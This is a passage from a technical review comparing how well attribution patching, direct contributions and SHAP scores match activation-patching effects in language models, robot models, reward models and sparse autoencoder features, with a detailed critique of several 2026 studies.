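| Pythia-410M, years | 384 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 208 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 208 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 1,024 | 0.41 | not reported | 86% |

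They call this global ranking strong. A τ of 0.35 means that the two lists put about 68% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.72 means 86%. The row with the highest τ has the lowest top-10 overlap. Across the seven rows, ρ between τ and overlap is −0.57. That could be chance with so few rows, but τ is clearly a poor guide here to whether the estimate finds the most important heads. Averaging may explain part of the mismatch. The overlaps appear to be averages over separate prompts, since a single pair of top-ten lists can only overlap by a multiple of 10%.

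A serious error on one head can have little effect on a rank correlation. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers found for the names task. Activation patching gives it an effect of 0.765, the 7th highest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept the 20 highest estimates would leave it out of the circuit.

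In a list of 144 heads, moving one head down 20 places and the 20 heads below it up by one lowers ρ by only 0.0008 and τ by 0.004. Adding the Hessian term raises this head's estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The term supplies 0.230 of the missing 0.591, so the remainder Φ accounts for most of the error.

With the correction, the top 26 heads on this task were the same as in the measured ranking, up from 96% overlap, but τ stayed at 0.567. If both results come from the same ranking, τ among the other 118 heads must be between 0.35 and 0.45. Pairs of these heads make up two-thirds of all pairs, so they largely determine the overall τ.

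### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error in gradient estimates comes mainly from the network's response after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. They compared the curvature of the whole network with that of each neuron's activation function. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

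For attention heads the conclusion follows almost automatically, because they patch a head's output, and every nonlinearity that the patch passes through comes later. For neurons the evidence is weaker. If a neuron has input z and output y = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dy) f″(z) + (d²M/dy²) f′(z)²

The comparison used f″(z) without its factor dM/dy. Since that factor differs between neurons, the correlation could be low even if the neuron's own curvature caused most of the error. The error measurements suggest that curvature did cause most of it. Only the activation function separates a neuron's input from its output, and in Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2% for patches to inputs and 4.3% for patches to outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%.

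The size of the component should also affect the accuracy of the estimate, because patching a smaller component usually makes a smaller change. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 learned features at each of two layers on the names task. Estimated and measured effects had an r of at least 0.9996 before any correction. Zhang and Wang did not report a rank correlation for these features, and as the Llama-3.1-70B result showed, r can be high even when the estimates rank the small effects poorly.

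### A warning score and a second-order correction

The Hessian term can be used to flag doubtful estimates. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, for which higher values mean a less reliable estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

R is the size of the Hessian term relative to the gradient estimate. In the example with M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), R is 0.25 for the small patch and 2 for the large one. For L4H11, R is 1.32, well above the paper's threshold of 0.3.

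On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, ρ between R and the actual relative error was 0.48. R separated bad estimates, those with errors above 50%, from acceptable ones with an AUC of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher R than a randomly chosen acceptable one 70% of the time. At the threshold of 0.3, R flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones, so R is more useful for identifying acceptable estimates than bad ones. R worked much better when the quarter of components with the smallest effects, or the quarter with the smallest patches, was excluded, with an AUC above 0.97.

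The correction adds the Hessian term to the estimate:

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which can be computed with a second backward pass through the gradient calculation. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and correct the estimate at each step, which should shrink the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². In the example with δ = 4, five steps give an estimate of 0.86, close to the true value of 0.98.

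The median error across heads fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The five heads with the largest measured effects are harder to estimate. The next table gives their average error as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
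| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not feasible |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not feasible |

On the names task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, to 47.5%, as in the second row of the toy example. The name swap moves the activations too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. Five steps reduced the error to 18%, which is below its uncorrected level. If the error had fallen in proportion to 1/K², it would have been about 2%.

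Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time along the same path, would also give the exact effect with enough steps, but on Pythia-410M names, 35 steps still left an error of 18.5%. On facts, the two methods agree closely with each other but not with the measured effects. Either the readout changes too abruptly along the path for this many steps to capture, or the estimate and the measurement correspond to slightly different interventions. In the second case, some of the disagreement isn't approximation error, which would help explain why the correction hardly changed τ.

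Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every component, computing R, and using R to choose which components to correct. On the names task in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with a reported 28% of the computation. But R already contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has computed R can add the one-step correction with almost no extra computation. The procedure can therefore save computation only on corrections with several steps.

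Another approach changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network. *RelP* (2025) tested such rules on the names task in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. Its estimates had a higher Pearson correlation with activation patching than those from ordinary attribution patching, most clearly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

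In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, proposed learning the errors from data. Their method, Guided-AP, uses the fact that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. For each layer of neurons, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn evenly from across the range of estimates, and record the error of each estimate.
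3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates exactly.
4. Add the median error of the 64 to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the overall error in eight of nine settings.

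They compared Guided-AP with spending the same time on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower on Gemma-2-9B and 11% to 24% lower on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The table shows one comparison on the names task in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Errors are percentages of the total measured effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
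|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Zhang and Wang's estimate for the one-step correction is lower, at about three times the compute of a backward pass, because they compute a single product Hδ for all components together. That product also includes interactions between the components' patches, which don't occur when patching one component alone.

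Average error can fall without the ranking improving. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order by signed value. Both Guided-AP and the simpler method also already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

Researchers analysing many prompts from one task can instead use Guided-AP to learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and used them to correct the estimates of each attention head's average effect on 100 new prompts. This lowered the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest, and the errors there may not represent those on other prompts. A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and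 is less than twice its size. Even where the error fell, they could not establish that the corrected averages identified the ten most important heads more accurately.

### Llama-3.1-70B and two robot models

In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a ρ of 0.60, an r of 0.983 and at least 90% overlap among the top heads. For normally distributed scores, a ρ of 0.60 corresponds to a τ of about 0.42, almost the same as Zhang and Wang's 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B. About 94% of all pairs of heads in the 70B model include no head from the top 150, so ρ could be mediocre even if the estimates for those 150 were excellent.

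Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made the same comparison in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. Within the part of the model that generates movements, they then restored the original activation in one layer at a time. They measured the squared difference between the model's predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

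| Model | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The p-values for π0.5 imply about 63 data points, which fits nine layers under seven kinds of alteration. With 63 independent points, ρ between unrelated lists would fall within ±0.25 in 95% of samples, so even 0.251 is weak evidence of agreement. If the points for GR00T also combine layers and alterations, its ρ could be high partly because some alterations have larger effects in every layer. Wulff and Cangelosi do not report ρ across layers for each alteration separately.

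Attribution patching and activation patching disagreed most in π0.5 when directions were reversed. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching predicted that restoring the original activation would change the error in the robot's movement by only 0.0002 to 0.0013. Restoring it actually reduced the error by 0.05 to 0.35. A researcher relying on the estimates would conclude that these layers carried almost no useful information about direction.

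The true change was much lower than the gradient estimate, which the squared readout alone can't explain. If the predicted movement changed linearly with the activation, the squared error would curve upward, and the true change could never be lower than the gradient estimate. The predicted movement must therefore respond nonlinearly to the patch, which is consistent with Wulff and Cangelosi's suggestion that the response has a threshold or saturates. They did not try a second-order correction, which might show whether the problem is curvature near the starting point or a more abrupt change.

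A low ρ therefore means different things in Llama-3.1-70B and π0.5. In Llama, r and the top-k overlap were high, so most of the disagreement was among heads with small effects. In π0.5, r was as low as ρ, and the estimates for some of the largest measured effects were close to zero.

### When the top of the ranking is enough

Kramár and colleagues proposed attribution patching as a filter before activation patching, so only the top of the ranking matters. Leaving out an important component is worse than including an unimportant one, because activation patching can correct only the second mistake. The usual protection is to patch more components than the final circuit needs. In GPT-2, patching the 30 heads with the highest estimates would include L4H11 and take about a fifth of the runs needed for all 144.

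The right test for a filter is top-k overlap at the k the researcher will use, or the share of the total effect that the selected components account for. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports the second measure for a model with 1,600 heads. The 20 heads with the highest estimates had only 48% of the combined effect of the true top 20, and the correlation across all heads was 0.36. The paper calls its estimates "a screen, not a measurement" and uses exact patches for the selected heads. A result like Llama's therefore can't be assumed for another model, and Pinier and colleagues note that their check of one model does not establish the same accuracy in the other 16 they studied.

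The whole ranking matters when a researcher relates importance to some other property of the components. Pinier and colleagues, for example, correlated patching scores with brain scores across all heads, using estimated patching scores for most of their models. Errors in the estimates pull such a correlation towards zero. If the errors are unrelated to the brain scores and the estimates have a ρ of 0.60 with the exact effects, the observed correlation will be roughly 0.6 times the true one. Their average of 0.017 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.03, which still supports their conclusion that the two scores are almost unrelated. An observed correlation of 0.3 would have been harder to interpret, since the true value could be about 0.5.

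The lower part of the ranking also matters for any claim that a component is unimportant, because L4H11 and the direction-sensitive layers of π0.5 had low estimates but large effects. Such a claim needs exact patches of the component on enough inputs to account for how much patching effects vary between inputs.

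## Reward models in which attribution and patching disagree

In April 2026, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf compared direct contributions with patching effects in *reward-lens* and found mostly negative correlations. Direct contribution can be exactly right and still rank components differently from patching because, unlike attribution patching, it isn't an estimate of the patching effect.

### A score made of 64 contributions

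A reward model scores a language model's answers. Engineers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. They then use the scores to train the language model, which can pick up any flaws in them.

Nadaf's reward models are transformers that output a score instead of predicting the next word. If h is the model's final vector at the last token, the score is

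r = w·h + b

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Splitting h into the token's embedding and the outputs of the 32 attention blocks and 32 MLPs gives

r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attnₗ + w·mlpₗ) + b

where l runs over the layers, numbered 0 to 31. The 64 terms in the sum are the components' direct contributions.

This split is exact for the equations above, but the real models normalise h before applying w. Nadaf's analysis treats the normalisation as part of w, although the models still apply it when they compute scores. Matching the real score would require multiplying w by the normalisation's learned weights and dividing every contribution by a number proportional to the length of h. For a single text, only the learned weights can change the ranking.

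The two models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each have 8 billion parameters. Skywork has a single weight vector w. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so no single w describes it. Nadaf used the average of its 19 weight vectors, so the ArmoRM results describe an average of the qualities rather than the score the model gives.

### Six correlations

Nadaf computed contributions for about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, and the comparison covers only the first pair in each of three categories. To patch a component, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced the component's activation with the one from the dispreferred answer, and measured the change in score. The paper calls this "noising". The coefficient is Spearman's ρ between the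 absolute contributions and the absolute patching effects.

| Category | ρ for Skywork (p-value) | ρ for ArmoRM (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |

Four of the six coefficients are negative, including all three with p-values below 0.05. The paper's caption incorrectly gives these counts as three and two. The web page for the *reward-lens* software describes the correlations as "never positive", which is true of the averages for the two models (−0.256 and −0.027) but not of ArmoRM's results on correctness and safety. Correcting for six tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only Skywork's helpfulness result would meet it.

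On that pair, the two measures favour opposite ends of the network.

| Rank | Largest contributions | Largest patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

The late MLPs had patching effects near zero. On Skywork's correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects: 15.75 for layer 11, 13.94 for layer 9 and 13.03 for layer 14. The contributions were more stable than the patching effects. In every category Nadaf tabulated, MLP 31 was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models.

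### Direct contribution and total effect

The correlation can be negative even when both lists are correct. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the effect with all other components held at their original values, while the total effect, which patching measures, includes how later components respond to the change.

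Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C, in successive layers. A adds 1 to the score. B reads A's output and adds twice that amount, and C reads B's output and adds 1.5 times that amount. The score is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

| Component | Direct contribution | Score without it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both lists are correct, and ρ between them is −1. The contributions add up to the score. The total effects add up to 14, because the 3 points from C depend on all three components and count towards each of them.

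McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct. Some negative correlation across the full depth of a reward model is therefore expected even without compensation, as in the example, where no component makes up for the loss of another.

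### Why compensation cannot explain the last MLP

Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP but that nothing later in the network can make up for the loss of an early layer.

This can't be right for MLP 31, which had the largest contribution. A component can compensate only if it runs after the patched one, and only the final normalisation and the weights w come after MLP 31. Normalisation can compensate to some extent, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed. If S is the normalisation's scaling factor before an intervention and S′ the factor after it, an output changes by

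(S/S′ − 1) × original output + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Removing a component usually shortens the final vector, so S/S′ is above 1 and the normalisation amplifies what remains. They estimate that this offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough indication. Cancelling a contribution of 5.6 to a score of 20 would take a much larger offset, because S′ would have to fall to 72% of S. Patching should also shorten the vector less than removal, since another activation replaces the original.

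Nadaf's formula for the patching effect, w·(h_clean − h_patched), leaves out even the normalisation. Under that formula, patching MLP 31 at the last token changes the score by exactly

w·c_preferred − w·c_dispreferred

where the two c's are the outputs of MLP 31 on the two answers. A contribution of 5.60 to the preferred answer can therefore go with an effect near zero if MLP 31 contributed about as much to the dispreferred answer, say 5.5. It would then raise both scores without helping the model to choose between them.

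McGrath and colleagues also define the direct effect of a replacement as a difference of this kind. They could usually ignore the replacement's contribution because it came from an unrelated prompt, and such a prompt would rarely favour the same next word. A reward model applies the same w to every answer, so the replacement may well contribute as much as the original. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) avoids this mismatch by ranking attention heads by the difference between their contributions in two runs, but it does not assume that these differences add up to the effect of an intervention.

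Nadaf's attribution function returns three lists: the contributions to the preferred answer, the contributions to the dispreferred answer, and the differences between them. The paper and its appendix don't specify which list was used to compute ρ. If it was the differences, equal contributions to both answers can't explain the result, because they would have cancelled before the comparison.

Another of Nadaf's measurements makes equal contributions less likely. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, the gap between Skywork's scores for the two answers reached half its final size, on average, at 90% of the network's depth. The last three or four layers therefore usually add more than half of the gap, so some late components must contribute different amounts to the two answers. The pair that Nadaf patched could be an exception.

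A simpler explanation is that the patching code copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. Suppose the preferred text has 100 tokens and the dispreferred text has 80. The patch changes positions 1 to 80, but the model computes the score at position 100. An MLP processes each position separately, and no attention block follows MLP 31 to carry the change to position 100. Patching MLP 31 would therefore have exactly zero effect, however much its outputs differ between the two texts.

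A patch to MLP 30 could reach position 100 only through the attention block in layer 31, while a patch to MLP 0 could pass through 31 attention blocks. The code would then understate the effects of late components most, which could itself make ρ negative. If the dispreferred text were longer, position 100 would instead receive an activation from the middle of that text. Nadaf does not report the lengths of the texts, so it is unclear how much this affected the six coefficients.

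A researcher could test for this problem by copying MLP 31's activation at one text's last token to the other text's last token, then comparing the patch's effect with the difference in MLP 31's contributions. Before normalisation, the two numbers must agree apart from rounding, because there is nothing else between MLP 31 and the score. If they don't, the fault is in the code or the bookkeeping.

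### Swapping first-layer activations between different texts

By contrast, the effects at the start of the network look too large. A patch that only turned the preferred answer into the dispreferred one would change the score by the gap between their scores, which averaged 6.4 for Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Patching MLP 0 changed the score by 30.31, so the patched score fell outside the range between the two answers' scores unless this pair's gap was nearly five times the average.

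A likely reason is that the patch damaged the computation. MLP 0 runs so early that its output depends heavily on the token at its own position. Position 40 might hold "because" in one answer and "bread" in the other. The patched model then combines the embedding of one word with the MLP output for the other, which doesn't happen with ordinary text.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, patching individual coordinates will eventually create unnatural activations. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the natural range, at a distance of 1.27. The problem probably grows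 with the difference between the texts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching effects contain interactions that increase with the distance between the original and patched activations.

The *reward-lens* software includes a version of patching that flags unnatural activations, but Nadaf does not report using it for the six coefficients. Its default setting would not have helped much, because it would flag almost every ordinary activation. It flags any activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the average (which accounts for the coordinates' spread and correlation) exceeds 2, but the typical distance for normally distributed activations with 4,096 coordinates is √4096 = 64.

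The large effects in the first layers may therefore show only that the model needs activations that match its input, as it does for any text, whichever answer people prefer. Pairs of equal length that differ in a single word would reduce this problem and also let every patch reach the last token. The software's documentation gives one such pair, in which the preferred answer is "2+2 equals 4" and the dispreferred one is "2+2 equals 5".

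### Self-repair in language models

Language models compensate for some interventions, a behaviour called self-repair. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 Small on the names task. When they removed the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads contributed more. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in whole layers. Removing one attention layer often increased the contribution of a later one, and late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the model's top word lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

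Self-repair of this size need not affect a rank correlation. If it restored 70% of every component's contribution, contributions of 3, 2 and 1 would have total effects of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and ρ would still be 1. Self-repair lowers ρ only if it differs between components. To make ρ negative, it would have to be so much stronger for large contributors that their total effects tended to fall below those of small ones.

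Rushing and Nanda found that it does differ a lot. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-410M, self-repair varied widely between tokens for the same head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token did not predict how much removing the head would change the logit.

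They also describe a mechanism that involves no backup. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later component reads that signal and subtracts 0.7x. The first component's direct contribution is x, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3x because the subtraction disappears too. This is the A, B, C example with a minus sign. A signal's total effect is larger than its direct effect when later components build on it, and smaller when they oppose it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair in the names task to two heads that oppose the signal.

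Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and matched each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a range of values and measured how much each later unit then contributed to the verdict:

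contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the "dose", which is 1 at the neuron's original activation and −1 at its activation on the matched statement. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Units with negative slopes already oppose the neuron's signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal weakens, so no component has to detect the damage or switch on in response.

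Two interventions on the same component can also disagree because they give different doses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one. Swapping the activations gives a dose of −1. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −9, far beyond anything either statement produces. In the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5%, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, probably because swapping an activation need not shorten the final vector. Nadaf also swapped activations, which is another reason to doubt that normalisation cancelled the effect of MLP 31.

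Backups do exist, however, and they create a problem for patching as well as for attribution. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because backup heads took over. They then tested whether various scores could pick out the eight known backups. The best attribution score computed on the intact model had an AUC of 0.665, and removing heads one at a time gave 0.603, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main three raised the AUC to 0.941. A high correlation with single-component interventions would therefore not show that an attribution method had found the backups.

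Nadaf expects the disagreement between attribution and patching to widen in larger models as redundant paths multiply. On the names task, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that self-repair weakens with size. They split the outcome of removing a set of heads exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the lost direct contribution. Release is how much the suppressing heads reduce their opposition, backup is the net change in all other components' contributions, and the last term is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from release and 0.51 from backup.

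Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12. If reward models behave similarly, self-repair should create a smaller gap between direct contributions and total effects in larger models. Early layers' effects on later ones could still create a gap. A single task with templated sentences also can't establish a general trend.

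Some interventions on language models appear to help the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the largest contributors together and calculated the ratio of the drop in the correct word's logit to the sum of their contributions. In GPT-2, this ratio was negative. Measuring the difference between two logits instead removed the problem, because a shift common to all logits cancels out. A reward model gives only one score per answer, so to cancel a common shift, a researcher would have to patch the same component on two answers and measure the difference between their scores.

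### What one pair per category can support

The six coefficients come from one pair of answers in each of three categories. On these pairs, contributions and patching effects, as the software computed them, gave different rankings. Each p-value applies to the relation between the two lists for a single pair, so it doesn't indicate how often other pairs would give a negative ρ.

A single pair also can't represent its whole category, so Skywork's ρ may differ between helpfulness (−0.445) and safety (−0.067) because of the particular answers, their lengths or the topic. If each model's three pairs were random draws, a 95% interval for the average ρ would run from −0.73 to 0.21 for Skywork and from −0.58 to 0.52 for ArmoRM. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual coefficients are only point estimates but considers the overall conclusion robust because it rests on six combinations of model and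 category. These combinations share the same three categories and the same patching code, so a fault in the code could affect all six.

Nadaf recommends using attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. This advice is sound whatever caused the negative coefficients, because direct contribution leaves out a component's effects through later components. The redundancy explanation has much less support, and testing more pairs would not settle it unless the patches also reached the last token. If they did, about 16 pairs per model would be enough to estimate the average ρ to within roughly ±0.1, assuming ρ varies between pairs as much as it did here. At 30 minutes a pair, this would take eight hours per model.

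## SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP ranks sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small by their effect on the model's sentiment. The coefficient depended heavily on which features they scored, much as Nadaf's six coefficients depended on the pair of answers used for each. Their first sample of 20 features gave an importance ρ of −0.083, ten such samples averaged +0.264, and all 116 eligible features gave +0.256.

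### Sparse autoencoders

At every token, the residual stream of GPT-2 Small holds 768 numbers, and few of them have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites such an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give the usual form:

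z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + W_dec z

Here x is the original activation, z lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ keeps the activations from going below zero, and the W's and b's are learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activation, so most features are zero on any given token. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed's SAE has about 43 features for every dimension of the residual stream.

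Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This shows when the feature is active but not what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes three claims about a sentiment feature. The feature may predict the sentiment of a text, editing it may change the model's sentiment, or the model may ordinarily use it to judge sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, and studies often have evidence only for the first.

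### Explaining a probe while editing GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP scores for two sentiment probes. The linear probe, a logistic regression on all 32,768 features at the last token of each review, classified 76.1% of validation reviews correctly. A penalty on its weights left only about 1,300 to 1,400 of them non-zero. The main comparison uses the 116 features that kept a non-zero weight and were active in at least 5% of validation reviews. The second probe, an MLP with 32 hidden units, received only these 116 features and classified 73.5% of reviews correctly.

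For the linear probe, the SHAP score of feature j on one sentence is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ is its activation and μⱼ is its average activation over 100 background reviews. Replacing xⱼ with μⱼ lowers the probe's output by exactly φⱼ. If the intervention were mean ablation of the probe's inputs, ρ would be 1 on every sentence. A low ρ with effects in GPT-2 must therefore come from differences between the probe and GPT-2, from the choice of intervention, or from averaging the scores over sentences.

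Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately because they wanted to test explanations against the language model they are meant to describe. But a probe can be accurate and still use different features from the model. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features always have the same activation and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first feature predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that feature has no effect on the output. The penalty in Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe makes such cases more likely, because it tends to keep one of several near-duplicate features and drop the others.

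The probe also read only the last token, while most of the steering experiments changed a feature at every token. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that about 30% to 37% of the features they examined had a noticeable estimated ablation effect, although a last-token probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token.

A third difference lies in the output: the probes predict people's sentiment labels, while the readout is GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful".

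Attribution scores match measured effects better when they explain the model's own output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) compared gradient estimates with exact effects for SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 30 inputs. The estimates were generally good but sometimes too low, with the main exceptions in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated Gradients improved them considerably. Zhang and Wang's near-perfect correlation for learned features in GPT-2 also came from gradients of the model's own output. These results qualify Xie and Al-Moubayed's statement that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined whether attribution rankings of SAE features match measured effects. Their study may well be the first to do so for SHAP, but it is not the first for attribution in general.

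### One draw of 20 features, ten draws and all 116

To steer a feature, Xie and Al-Moubayed added an amount proportional to its typical activation. They replaced the layer-7 activation with the SAE's reconstruction in both the baseline and steered runs, so that reconstruction error would not count as part of the feature's effect. They then computed importance faithfulness, which ignores signs, from SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 reviews.

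| Features scored | Tokens steered | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw of 20 | All | −0.083 | −0.298 |
| Average of ten draws of 20 (standard deviation) | All | +0.264 (0.184) | +0.189 (0.254) |
| All 116 | All | +0.241 | +0.210 |
| All 116 | Last only | +0.256 | +0.279 |

The main results for all 116 features, +0.256 and +0.279, came from last-token steering, but the draws of 20 used all-token steering, so they should be compared with the third row. The ten-draw averages are close to that row, as expected, because each random draw estimates the coefficient for the whole pool.

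The draws differed only in the candidate seed, the random seed that decides which features to score. GPT-2, the SAE, the probes and the SHAP scores stayed the same, so the variation doesn't show how the results would change with an SAE retrained from a new seed. The variation is also about as large as sampling alone would produce. If ρ were near zero, its estimates from draws of 20 features out of a pool of 116 would have a standard deviation of about 0.21.

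By that measure, the first draw was about 1.5 standard deviations below the full pool's coefficient for the linear probe and 2.4 below it for the MLP. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether the first draw was typical by counting how many of the ten draws had a coefficient at least as large in absolute value. For the MLP, half did. Ignoring the sign makes the first draw's coefficient of −0.298 look typical, even though the average was +0.189.

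For the linear probe, the first draw was the only one of the ten to give a negative coefficient. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the ten coefficients gave p = 0.0039. Because their average was positive, that value requires nine positive coefficients and one negative coefficient closer to zero than the rest. The first draw's coefficient, −0.083, had the smallest absolute value of the ten. A researcher who had stopped after that draw would have reported no relation, or a slightly negative one.

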